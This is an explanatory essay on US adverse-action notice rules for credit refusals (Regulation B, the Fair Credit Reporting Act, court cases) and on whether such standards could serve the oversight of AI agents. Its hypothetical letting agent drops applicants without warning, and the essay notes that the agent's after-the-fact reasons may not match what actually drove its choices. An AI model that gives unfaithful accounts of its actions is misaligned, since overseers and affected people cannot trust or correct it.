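# Adverse-action explanation standards and the oversight of autonomous AI agents

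## What is an adverse-action notice, and why consider it for AI agents?

An adverse-action notice is the letter a US lender sends to tell an applicant that it has refused credit, and why. "Adverse action" is the legal term for a refusal, termination or unfavourable change that triggers a duty to notify the person affected. In lending, it includes a denied loan, a cancelled card and worse terms on an existing account. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Landlords, government agencies and, under newer state laws, companies that automate decisions about people now have similar duties. Some lenders were already scoring applicants by formula in 1976, so lenders have half a century of experience in explaining refusals based on a formula.

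The letter below is invented. It is shorter than the sample letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002* but follows their form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes the lending rules, publishes those samples for creditors to copy.

> September 14, 2026
>
> Dear Ms Alvarez,
>
> We cannot approve your application for a car loan of $12,000. The principal reasons are:
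>
> - Length of employment
> - Insufficient bank references
> - Number of recent inquiries on your credit report
>
> We used a report from Midland Credit Bureau (200 Main Street, Springfield; 800-555-0100). The bureau did not make this decision and cannot explain it. If you ask within 60 days, the bureau must give you a free copy of the report, and you may dispute any errors in it.
>
> The bureau also gave us your credit score, which was 612 on September 10, on a scale from 300 to 850. The key factors that lowered it were late payments and the number of recent inquiries.
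>
> The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. You can send complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, Washington, DC.

Most of the letter concerns the credit bureau. The lender's own reasons take up three lines. These are the "principal reasons", the factors that mattered most to the decision, which the notice must include. Each line gives a factor but not how much it counted or what would have been enough. ("Inquiries" are lenders' past requests for the same report.) The key factors behind the credit score form a separate list because they explain the score the bureau supplied, not how the lender used it.

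### How the duty arose

The paragraph about the credit bureau is the older part of the notice. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refused someone because of a bureau's report had to tell them so and give the bureau's name and address. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit explained in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983) that the purpose was to let people ask the bureau what it held on them. The lender did not have to say what in the report had counted against the applicant. In 1975, Representative Leonor Sullivan said that, as a result, people went to the bureau, read their files and found nothing that looked adverse. Her complaint and the congressional committees' reports are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *HR6516 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), the White House file on the bill that finally dealt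 with the problem.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, passed in between, outlawed credit discrimination by sex or marital status but contained no explicit right to reasons. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rules under the Act at the time, proposed to let rejected applicants ask for reasons. Sullivan wanted that right in the statute, where no lender could challenge it, but lost in committee on an 18–18 tie. The Senate put a version of the right into its own bill, and the House negotiators accepted it. The 1976 amendments, which President Ford signed that March, also extended the ban on discrimination to race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights.

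The Senate committee called this the first right in federal legislation to a statement of reasons for refused credit. It reported that, with few exceptions, lenders had told people only that they were rejected, apparently because no law required more and explaining took effort and risked embarrassment. The committee took its models from the exceptions, such as a 1974 form letter that said the lender's investigation had found nothing unfavourable, declined the request over length of residence, and invited the applicant to reapply later. The committee expected a short checklist of this sort, and its draft asked only for a "concise indication" of the applicant's deficiencies. The final Act is stricter and requires a statement of reasons to contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

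Cost was the main objection. Senator Jake Garn warned that written notices could cost millions of dollars, which consumers would end up paying. Senator Jesse Helms added that no survey showed that consumers were dissatisfied, and that the paperwork would drive small merchants out of lending and leave credit to the big firms. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare answered, in a memorandum in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file, that almost all of these lenders already had to send the 1970 notice, so the extra cost would be negligible. This argument is persuasive about the cost of mailing notices, but less so about the work of finding out the reasons, which the 1970 notice had never required. As a compromise, Congress let lenders wait to give reasons until an applicant asked, and let the smallest lenders give them orally.

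The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and narrowed other parts of its lending rules in 2026, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the notice requirement still applies.

### What the reasons are for

The Senate committee gave three purposes, and they ask for somewhat different things from a reason.

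The first purpose of requiring explanations was deterrence. The committee argued that lenders would stop discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". A loan officer who must give a written reason needs one that is acceptable to state. Congress had evidence that some refusals had no such reason. Lenders often cut off customers at about 65, yet 1.63% of the balances owed to the retailer Montgomery Ward by customers of 65 and over were two to eight months overdue, compared with 7.95% for those aged 18 to 24, according to company figures in the House report in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library file.

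An adverse-action notice deters discrimination only if it states the true reason for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if the notice need not match the actual basis, a lender can refuse someone over a protected characteristic and give an innocuous reason. They also note that notices mainly deter deliberate unequal treatment. A lender can send truthful notices while using a formula that unintentionally disadvantages one group.

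The second purpose was education. Rejected applicants would learn where they fell short, such as a short residence in the area, a recent change of job, or too much existing debt, to use the committee's examples. Someone who knows this can pay down a balance, wait, or try a lender with other standards, and the committee hoped lenders would compete more as a result. An accurate reason can still be too vague to serve this purpose. "Length of employment", for example, may leave Ms Alvarez guessing whether she needs six more months or five more years.

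Notices were also meant to expose errors. A lender may have acted on a wrong or missing fact, and the applicant is often the only person who can tell. A stated reason makes the older right to see one's file far more useful, because it shows the applicant which entry to check. Committee members had heard of lenders who volunteered their reasons, received a correction, and then made a profitable loan they would otherwise have refused. To expose errors, a reason has to be specific enough to trace to a particular piece of data.

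### From one score to a series of actions

In the credit scoring that Congress looked at in 1976, a lender gave an applicant points for about eight to twelve characteristics and compared the total with those of past customers. Suppose a lender uses only three characteristics and approves anyone with at least 75 points. Ms Alvarez gets 35 of a possible 40 for income, 25 of 30 for bank references and 5 of 30 for time in her job. Her total is 65, so the lender refuses her. Modern scoring models are much more complicated, but the lender still chooses the inputs in advance, the model still produces one number, and the applicant has still asked for a decision.

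An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Its trajectory is the ordered record of what it read, wrote and did in one task.

Suppose a property manager instructs an agent to fill a vacant flat. The agent reads forty enquiries and looks up some of the senders online. It emails twelve of them for proof of income, drops the four who have not answered by the next morning, and books viewings for five of the rest. One of the four has lost the flat, although no one scored her or refused her at any point. The agent also chose its own inputs by deciding whom to look up, and every later step depended on what it found. "She did not reply in time" might be true of the step at which the agent dropped her, but it would omit an important reason if the agent had emailed her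 last because of something it read about her.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, therefore separate three things that a credit score combines: what the model outputs, what the agent decides, and what the agent does. They want an auditable chain that links these three, runs from the source data to the effects of the action, and includes an entry for each handoff between agents. A complete chain would establish what happened and in what order, but not, by itself, why the agent took one step rather than another.

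### Who the explanation is for

The woman who lost the flat is an affected person, meaning someone who bears the consequences of a decision or action, whether or not they applied for anything. She needs a short, comprehensible explanation early enough to correct a fact, try again or complain. Two hundred pages of logs would not help her, and might expose information about the other thirty-nine people who wrote in.

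The property manager is the instructing party, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. She wants to know whether the agent did what she asked, and whether to change her instructions, reverse something or switch the agent off. The log may be exactly what she needs, and an explanation is more useful to her before the agent acts than afterwards. She may also need an explanation herself before she can explain the agent's conduct to a disappointed tenant. Traditional lending hardly has this audience, because the lender both makes the decision and writes the notice, and everyone presumes that it knows its own reasons.

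Regulators and courts need evidence to determine whether anyone broke a rule and who is answerable. The party under scrutiny often has a motive to give a slanted account, and regulators and courts may need to compare thousands of cases to see a pattern that no single letter would reveal. The 1976 amendments already provided for these needs separately from the applicant's. The applicant gets a brief statement of reasons, while the Attorney General may sue over a pattern of violations, and the statute leaves a lender's credit-granting standards open to discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents.

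### Faithful, post-hoc and counterfactual explanations

A faithful explanation accurately represents what produced the decision or action. Ms Alvarez lost 35 points, 25 of them for length of employment and five for income, so "length of employment" is a faithful reason for refusing her and "income" would be a poor one.

A counterfactual explanation states what different facts would have led to a different result. If three more years in the job are worth ten points, the lender could write, "With three more years in your present job, you would have qualified."

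A post-hoc explanation is constructed after the decision, either with a separate method or by asking the system. The property manager might ask her agent the next day why it dropped the woman, and the agent might write that the woman's documents were late. That could be correct, but the agent composes the answer when asked, so the answer isn't guaranteed to match whatever produced the earlier choice. A post-hoc explanation can still be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the decision, and a counterfactual can likewise be true or false.

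Researchers have several tests for whether an explanation is faithful, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the factors that the explanation names and checks whether they still support the result. Another removes those factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has a recent bankruptcy or an income below a minimum, and an applicant has both problems. "Bankruptcy" passes the first test because it is enough for a refusal, but it fails the second because the lender would still have refused the applicant without it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone does not determine the right test, and that the choice has to depend on what form the explanation takes, which rules govern it and what people use it for. Their conclusion is about models that turn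 one input into one output. A trajectory has hundreds of steps that each affect the next, so there are many more things that a reason could describe accurately or inaccurately.

Whether something like the adverse-action notice could help people oversee AI agents is partly a factual question and partly a legal one. The factual question is whether anyone can give specific, true reasons for an agent's actions and tell them apart from reasons that only sound right. On the legal side, lending law, housing law, European data protection law, the new state rules and constitutional due process each set their own standard for an adequate explanation, and each standard developed around a recognisable decision about an identifiable person. The legal questions are which of those standards people could adapt to a system that acts over many steps, which steps would need explaining, and who would owe the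 explanation to whom. Another is which standards would fail, either because no one could comply or because compliance would produce a letter that helps nobody.

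## What must a lender tell someone it turns down?

Regulation B, the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, sets out how lenders must honor the right to "specific reasons." The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains the rules on notices, with official comments on how to apply them to scoring formulas, human judgment or a mix of both.

### Which decisions require a notice

The CFPB's definition of adverse action covers closing an account, worsening its terms, refusing to raise a credit limit, and refusing to lend roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. If the lender offers Ms Alvarez $8,000 instead of $12,000 and she accepts, that is not adverse action. Nor is a change that affects all or nearly all of a class of accounts, so a card issuer can raise everyone's rate without sending adverse-action notices. But if it closes only its accounts with limits under $400,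 it must send each of those customers a notice.

Several other refusals fall outside the definition of adverse action. A card issuer owes no explanation when it declines a purchase because the card has expired, the amount exceeds the limit, or a burst of spending suggests fraud. It can also close an account without sending a notice if the holder is currently behind on payments, but it generally must send one if it acts on a past delinquency. A lender also owes no explanation when the law forbids the loan or when it doesn't offer that type of credit. The exception for card purchases is large because software can single out one customer and refuse her purchase without the issuer having to say why.

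A person can become an applicant without filling in a form. Suppose a woman phones a bank to ask about mortgages. If the loan officer only describes the bank's general policies, she has made an inquiry and the bank owes her no notice. If the officer considers her details, decides that the bank would not lend to her because of a past bankruptcy, and tells her so, the bank has refused an application. Whether she has applied depends on how the lender responds, not on what she thought she was asking for. If the bank looked her up and decided not to pursue her without telling her, it would apparently owe her no notice, and she would be in much the same position as the woman who lost the flat.

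### Deadlines and contents

The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. An application is complete once the lender has everything it normally considers, including credit reports and other material from third parties. A lender could delay the start of the 30 days by ordering reports late, so the regulation requires it to collect the information with reasonable diligence. The lender also has 30 days to give notice after taking adverse action on an existing account, and 90 days after making a counteroffer that the applicant does not take up.

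The notice must be in writing and must state what the lender did, give the lender's name and address, set out the ban on discrimination, and name the federal agency that supervises the lender. The lender must also either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has another 30 days to answer, so even an applicant who asks immediately may wait about two months from her completed application to learn why the lender refused her.

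When a business has revenue above $1 million, the lender must tell it the decision within a reasonable time, orally or in writing, but must give written reasons only if the business requests them in writing. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all the required information orally.

Another rule covers applications that someone submits to several lenders on the applicant's behalf. If the applicant accepts one lender's offer, the others need not notify her. If she accepts none, every lender that refused her must give notice, directly or through a third party. A joint notice that gives reasons must make clear which lender each reason came from. A lender is not liable for a third party's mistake in the notice if the lender passed on accurate information in time and has reasonable procedures to prevent mistakes.

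This rule could become more important because 63% of US adults would let an AI agent compare credit offers, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If an agent applied to six lenders and its user accepted the only offer she received, the other five would appear to owe her no notice, and she might never learn that they had refused her or why.

### What makes a reason adequate

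The regulation requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reason or reasons. It explicitly bars a lender from citing only its internal standards or policies, or saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Either answer might be true, but it would be equally true of many other rejected applicants.

The official comments do not require a specific number of reasons, but they advise that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender that uses a credit scoring system must still disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if there are more than four. The comments set no threshold for how much a factor must count to be "principal", which leaves lenders some discretion when many inputs each have a small effect on a model's score.

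The reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored. If it uses a scoring system, the reasons can relate only to factors in the score. A lender that turns an applicant down because of the age of her car must write "age of automobile", even if she cannot see what that has to do with repaying a debt.

Accuracy does not require much detail, however. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant can guess that hers was too short. But if the reason is "number of credit accounts", she might not know whether she has too many or too few, since a model could lower her score for either.

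One of the CFPB's sample forms is a checklist of 23 reasons plus "other", and includes the bare phrase "length of employment". Another is a letter in which the lender can tick a line stating that the applicant's employment "is not of sufficient length to qualify". Both are acceptable, but the letter is more helpful.

A lender that uses these forms properly satisfies the requirement to state reasons, but the CFPB's comments on the forms warn against ticking whichever box comes closest. A lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", as Ms Alvarez's lender did, because "insufficient credit references" would describe a broader factor. A lender whose real reason is not on the list must add it or write it under "other".

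### Choosing reasons from a score

When a score combines several factors, most rejected applicants lose points on all of them, so the lender has to decide which losses were the principal reasons for the rejection. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

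Suppose a lender scores people on payment history, utilisation (the share of their available credit they are using) and length of credit history, and approves anyone with at least 75 points. An applicant gets 45, and the lender wants to give her two reasons for turning her down.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
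| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 25 |
| Utilisation | 15 | 22 | 7 | 35 | 20 |
| Length of history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 24 | 14 |
| Total | 45 | 77 | 32 | 104 | 59 |

If the lender compares her with people near the pass mark, it will list length of history and payment history. If it compares her with all applicants, it will list payment history and utilisation. Both notices comply with the rule, and her application and the scoring formula are the same. But if she reads "length of history", she may conclude that she can only wait, whereas if she reads "utilisation", she may start paying down her cards.

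The lists differ because applicants as a whole do much better than borderline ones on payment history and utilisation, but about the same on length of history. The comparison with borderline applicants seems closer to what most people mean by the reason for a refusal. Her shortfalls against them add up to 32 points, about the 30 she needed, so they roughly account for the difference between her and someone the lender only just approved. Her shortfalls against all applicants add up to 59, because that average includes many people who passed easily. But the CFPB's sample letter for scored applications lists the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", which fits the wider comparison better.

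Improving the factors on either list would not necessarily get her approved. If she raised her length of history and payment history to the averages near the pass mark, she would have 70 points and the lender would refuse her again. She would need five more points from another factor, such as utilisation, which was not on that notice.

The notice does not have to say which comparison the lender made. The lender can also calculate the averages when it develops the scoring system or while it is using it, and the ranking could change if its applicants have changed in between. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. Measuring each factor against the maximum available points, as in Ms Alvarez's example, would have to meet that test, and so would newer methods that use Shapley values to divide a model's output among its inputs.

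### Human judgment, mixed systems and automatic refusals

When a loan officer decides without a score, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. Regulation B calls this way of deciding a judgmental system.

Many lenders could combine a score with human review, and the comments tell them to take the reasons from the part that the applicant failed. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores under 60, passes anyone with 75 or more, and sends everyone in between to a loan officer:

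- An applicant with 45 points gets reasons from the score.
- An applicant with 80 passes the score, but an officer who makes a final check refuses him over his irregular income. His reasons must come from the officer's review, even if income was also part of the score.
- An applicant with 68 goes to the officer, who refuses her. Her reasons must come from both the score and the review, and the advice about four reasons applies to the combined list.

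Some lenders also refuse people automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy or a bad history with the same lender. They must then disclose that specific fact.

Within Regulation B, the rule for combined systems comes closest to requiring an explanation of a sequence of decisions. Lenders can apply it because they can tell where each stage ends and whether the applicant passed it. The rule would be harder to apply to the letting agent, which decided whom to look up, whom to email first and when to stop waiting, because none of these steps had a pass mark.

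It is also unclear which of these comments would govern an AI system that reads a loan application and recommends a refusal. The regulation defines a judgmental system as anything other than a statistically sound scoring system that the lender develops from data on past applicants and periodically revalidates. A general-purpose AI model would probably not qualify, so it would be "judgmental" by default. But the comment on judgmental systems refers to what "the person making the decision" reviewed, and there might be no such person. According to the CFPB's comments, the regulation's definition exists to settle when lenders may use an applicant's age, so it is weak evidence of how the notice rules should treat AI. The general requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors considered would apply in any case.

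### When information is missing

The first box on the sample checklist is "Credit application incomplete," which a lender could be tempted to overuse. Regulation B permits this reason only if the applicant could have provided the missing information and the lender cannot make a decision without it. If the lender has enough information to decide, it must do so on the merits and give its real reasons.

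A lender can respond to an incomplete application with a written notice of what it needs instead of a refusal. The notice must set a reasonable deadline and warn the applicant that the lender will not consider the application further if she misses it. If she replies in time, the lender must decide and notify her in the usual way. If she replies late, the lender may require a new application. If she never replies, the lender doesn't have to send another notice but must still keep its records, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a Federal Reserve guide for banks.

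The letting agent would not have met this rule, since it apparently never told the four people it dropped that they had a deadline. A lender that wanted to drop them for not replying would have had to warn each of them in writing and give them a reasonable time to respond.

### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file, must notify the consumer. For credit decisions, the Act defines adverse action as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

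Most of Ms Alvarez's letter meets this duty. It names the bureau and explains her rights to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score, its date and the range of possible scores, and list up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

These rights depend on where the information came from, as PYMNTS points out for rental history. If a consumer reporting agency supplied the record, the applicant learns the agency's name and can check the file. If the record came from another outside source, such as a former landlord, the lender need only tell her that she can write within 60 days to ask about the nature of the information. If she supplied the record herself, the Act gives her no additional rights. The weaker right to ask about the nature of the information would probably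 also cover what a lender's software found on the open web, where it is easy to mistake one person for another.

A lender cannot satisfy one law with the disclosures required by the other. If it refuses someone because a credit report shows overdue debts, it must give "delinquent credit obligations" as a reason and also name the bureau. Listing the key factors behind a credit score does not count as giving the lender's reasons either. An applicant can therefore receive two overlapping lists, as Ms Alvarez did, and may struggle to see why they differ.

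### The circulars on complex algorithms

Most of these comments suit a scorecard whose points a lender can read off. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addresses lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. It concludes that these lenders must still give specific reasons, that the law does not permit them to use an algorithm if doing so prevents this, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence.

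The CFPB added in a footnote to the circular that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. This standard is demanding because a lender that cannot examine the model's reasoning directly may have nothing to check the approximation against.

In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB applied the warning about sample forms to lenders' use of artificial intelligence. A lender may not rely on the sample checklist of reasons if they do not specifically and accurately identify why its model rejected an applicant.

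The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other documents, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), a federal summary for small businesses, explains that the agency was reviewing all its guidance and did not want anyone to enforce these documents in the meantime. The summary adds that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that publishes legal manuals, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not dispute the documents' analysis or conclusions in its withdrawal notice.

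The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars mostly applied existing text, which remains in place. Regulation B still requires specific principal reasons, the comments still require them to be accurate, and the sample forms still carry the warning against simply checking the closest box. None of these provisions makes an exception for complicated models. Lenders and applicants did lose a direct official answer about such models, in particular the footnote on checking post-hoc explanations, which has no counterpart in the comments on choosing reasons. Consumer lawyers can still cite the withdrawn documents in court, as NCLC (2025) explains, but a lender can reply that the agency no longer endorses them.

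### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule changing Regulation B. It took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. According to the CFPB's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

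Under the effects test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if it did not intend the harm. It could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well. The test had been in Regulation B since 1977. Under the new text, the Act does not provide for the test, but a lender may still be liable if it intentionally uses a neutral factor as a proxy for a protected characteristic.

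The revised Regulation B still requires lenders to notify applicants of adverse action. The CFPB's summary lists these notices among the regulation's subjects, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, which fiercely criticizes the rule, includes the section on notices among the parts left unchanged. Notices may now matter more to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because she has to show intent under the new text, and a list of the factors the lender actually scored could be her first sign of a proxy. But the list would help her only a little, because a reason such as "Type of occupation", one of the CFPB's samples, doesn't reveal which occupations lost points or why the lender chose to score them.

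Two lawsuits in separate federal courts challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a court in Washington, DC to set it aside. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Both suits concern the changes the rule made, so lenders will owe the same notices whoever wins.

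A separate CFPB rule of May 1, 2026 removed the reasons for refusals from the small-business lending data that lenders must collect and report. A small business can still find out why a lender turned it down, but regulators have lost an easy way to compare those reasons across thousands of refusals.

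## How have courts and regulators judged lenders' stated reasons?

The official comments allow short reasons but do not establish how specific a reason must be. In the 1980s, federal courts disagreed about whether phrases of only a few words were specific enough.

### How short a reason can be

In September 1980, Terry Fischl, a 27-year-old homeowner in New Orleans, applied to General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), the carmaker's lending arm, to borrow $12,000 towards a BMW. He earned about $4,000 a month and had a top rating on his existing accounts. GMAC refused him because his credit history was short and showed no monthly payments as large as the new loan would require. Its system ignored his mortgage. The only reason in its letter was "credit references are insufficient". GMAC also marked the section on outside sources "disclosure inapplicable", although it had used a credit bureau's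 report, which listed one of his two current jobs as a past one.

The trial court ruled for GMAC because its phrase closely resembled "insufficient credit references", which was on the official checklist. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed in 1983, reasoning that the checklist phrase meant too few references, whereas GMAC's phrase implied that something was wrong with the ones Fischl had. Few applicants would notice this distinction. The court argued more convincingly that, even if the phrases meant the same thing, GMAC's was "misleading, or at best excessively vague". Fischl could not use it to improve his application, correct an error or guard against discrimination, and a GMAC employee admitted at trial that it could cover many things. GMAC gave Fischl better reasons when he telephoned, but the court held that this did not make up for the letter.

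The Fifth Circuit accepted an equally short reason in *O'Dowd v. South Central Bell* (1984). The telephone company demanded a $100 deposit from George O'Dowd, a customer of more than twenty years, "due to your past payment record". Its computer had flagged his account for four late payments in a year, and an employee checked the record before writing to him. Late payment was the only reason for the demand, and O'Dowd admitted that he had received at least three overdue notices, so he could tell exactly what the company meant. Fischl could not tell what GMAC meant because its phrase covered several factors and he did not know the lender's standards.

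Sara Higgins had a harder case because the retailer J.C. Penney had used a scoring formula to refuse her a credit card. The retailer told her that her score was too low and that the main factors were "credit bureau/delinquent history", "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references". She wrote twice more to ask what this meant and received identical form letters that added little. In fact, the formula favoured people with a checking account over those with only savings, and she had also lost points for having no major bank card or petrol card.

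In *Higgins v. J.C. Penney* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri accepted all three stated reasons, though it called the issue "a close question". The court would probably have found a violation if it had not deferred to the Federal Reserve's guidance that a lender can simply name the factor. It declined to follow *Fischl*, which it thought contradicted that guidance. It reasoned that Higgins knew she had only a savings account and should have suspected that a lender would want more.

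This inference is much easier for someone who already knows how the formula works. It is also reliable only if the formula matches common sense. If a model subtracted points for something most people consider a strength, an applicant who reasoned as the court expected would reach the wrong conclusion.

The deference in *Higgins* is less secure now. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency's reading. However, Congress expressly told an agency to write the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Soon after *Loper Bright*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a different part of Regulation B. Goodwin's *Seventh Circuit Revives CFPB’s ECOA Action Alleging Discrimination Against Prospective Applicants* (2024), a law firm's summary, found no sign that the new approach had affected the result. The Act separately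 protects lenders that follow official guidance in good faith, but under *Fischl* they lose that protection if a checklist reason misdescribes the factors they used.

J.C. Penney's notices drew attention again after *Higgins*, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the company for failing to explain credit refusals properly. The FTC's consumer protection director, Jodie Bernstein, complained that such failures deprived people of the chance to improve their credit records.

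### Who must give reasons, and when

Some lenders have argued that they owed no reasons at all. In the Fifth Circuit's *Jochum v. Pico Credit Corporation of Westbank, Inc.* (1984), a couple had applied for a home improvement loan. Their contractor told them that Pico had approved it, and did the work. Pico then discovered three court judgments against the couple, totaling about $6,000, which would have ranked ahead of its own mortgage on the house, and refused to pay out the loan. Pico argued that this was not adverse action, because the couple had agreed that the loan depended on a valid mortgage. The court held that Pico had denied them credit and owed them written reasons, even if it had explained the refusal by telephone, as it claimed. The couple did not have to allege discrimination, because the right to reasons does not depend on it.

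The court also quoted the Senate committee's view that a formal statement of reasons is appropriate "only where there is an equally formalized application for credit". The committee was explaining why a shopper whose card fails at the till gets no letter. By the same reasoning, most of what an AI agent does to people who never applied for anything would not require a statement of reasons.

The Seventh Circuit had to decide who must explain a credit denial when an intermediary makes the decision. Gateway, a car dealer, sent Tonja Treadway a mailing that described her as "pre-approved" for financing. It had taken her name from a list of people who had recently filed for bankruptcy. Gateway read her credit report, concluded that no lender would accept her, and did not send her application to any. Then, by her account, it told her that a bank would finance a new car if she found a cosigner. Her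 godmother signed the papers, which made the godmother the buyer and sole owner, not a cosigner. Treadway learned that Gateway had never sent out her application only after she had sued.

In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile Inc* (2004), the Seventh Circuit held that a car dealer was a creditor that had taken adverse action against an applicant, so it owed her the reasons. Gateway argued that it could not deny credit because it had no power to grant it. The court replied that courts often deny motions they have no power to grant. Gateway had assessed Treadway's creditworthiness and ended her application, as a lender would have done, and it regularly did this to customers. The court warned that if dealers did not have to give reasons, they could throw away the file of every minority applicant and "none would be the wiser".

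The ruling has a large gap, which the court acknowledged in a footnote. A dealer that sends an application to at least one lender generally owes no notice for leaving out the others, because that lender makes the decision and can explain it. A dealer could therefore send an unwanted customer's application only to a lender that is sure to refuse it. The customer would get the lender's reasons but would not learn why the dealer chose that lender. An AI agent that shops for loans would also choose which lenders receive each application.

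In *Madrigal v. Kline Oldsmobile, Inc.* (2005), two lenders turned down a customer's financing, but the dealer kept trying. It found a third and paid that lender to cut its rate from 6.5% to the 5.49% the customer wanted. She sued because she had received no written reasons, but the Eighth Circuit held that the dealer had never refused her anything.

Courts have also disagreed with regulators about whether lenders owe notices to people who already have credit. A trial court ruled that a customer who was not currently asking for credit was not an "applicant" and so had no right to a notice. Under that ruling, a lender could close a customer's account without telling her why. Four federal agencies asked the Seventh Circuit to reverse the ruling, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB, FTC, DOJ, Federal Reserve Board file joint amicus brief* (2021). Regulation B's definition of an applicant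 includes someone who has already received credit, while the Act's definition refers only to someone who applies for credit or for its renewal or continuation.

### When a decision is "based on" a report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a notice when adverse action is "based in whole or in part on" a consumer report. The leading case on what that phrase means is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), which combined suits against two car insurers.

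GEICO used Ajene Edo's credit score to choose which of its four companies would insure him and at what price. It also calculated what it would have offered him with a "neutral" score, which ignored his credit history. The offer would have been the same, so GEICO sent no adverse-action notice. Edo argued that he was entitled to one because a better score would have got him a lower price.

The Court held that even a new customer's first price can count as an "increase", which is a form of adverse action in insurance. But it agreed with GEICO that the credit report must have been a necessary condition of the higher price, and that the price should be compared with what the customer would have paid if the insurer had ignored his credit.

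Suppose an insurer charges $700 to drivers with excellent credit, $900 to those with a neutral score and $1,100 to those with poor credit. If an error in his credit file lowers a driver's rating from excellent to neutral, he pays $200 too much, but the insurer does not have to notify him, even though he needs to check his file. The government raised this objection. The Court accepted that some people would miss out on notices, but it feared that comparing everyone's price with the best one would produce so many notices that they would "go the way of junk mail".

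Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought that a company's actual review of a credit report should be enough to require a notice. He objected that companies can choose their own neutral score and may set it very low. He also pointed out that an insurer that rejects everyone without a credit report would never owe a notice for charging a high price, because its customers would have got no insurance at all if it had ignored their reports. The majority's concern about junk mail is reasonable, but its solution lets a company set the baseline that determines whether it owes a notice.

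The Court's test resembles the removal test in the earlier bankruptcy example, and GEICO could apply it because its computer could recalculate the price. The Court accepted that the test misses a factor when another factor alone would produce the same result. For example, if a driver's accidents alone would put him on the highest rate, the insurer does not have to notify him about his credit report.

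However, a credit report can lead a lender to refuse credit even if it contains nothing bad. The Fifth Circuit had already held that GMAC had to give Fischl notice about his credit bureau report, because GMAC refused him partly because the report showed so little credit history.

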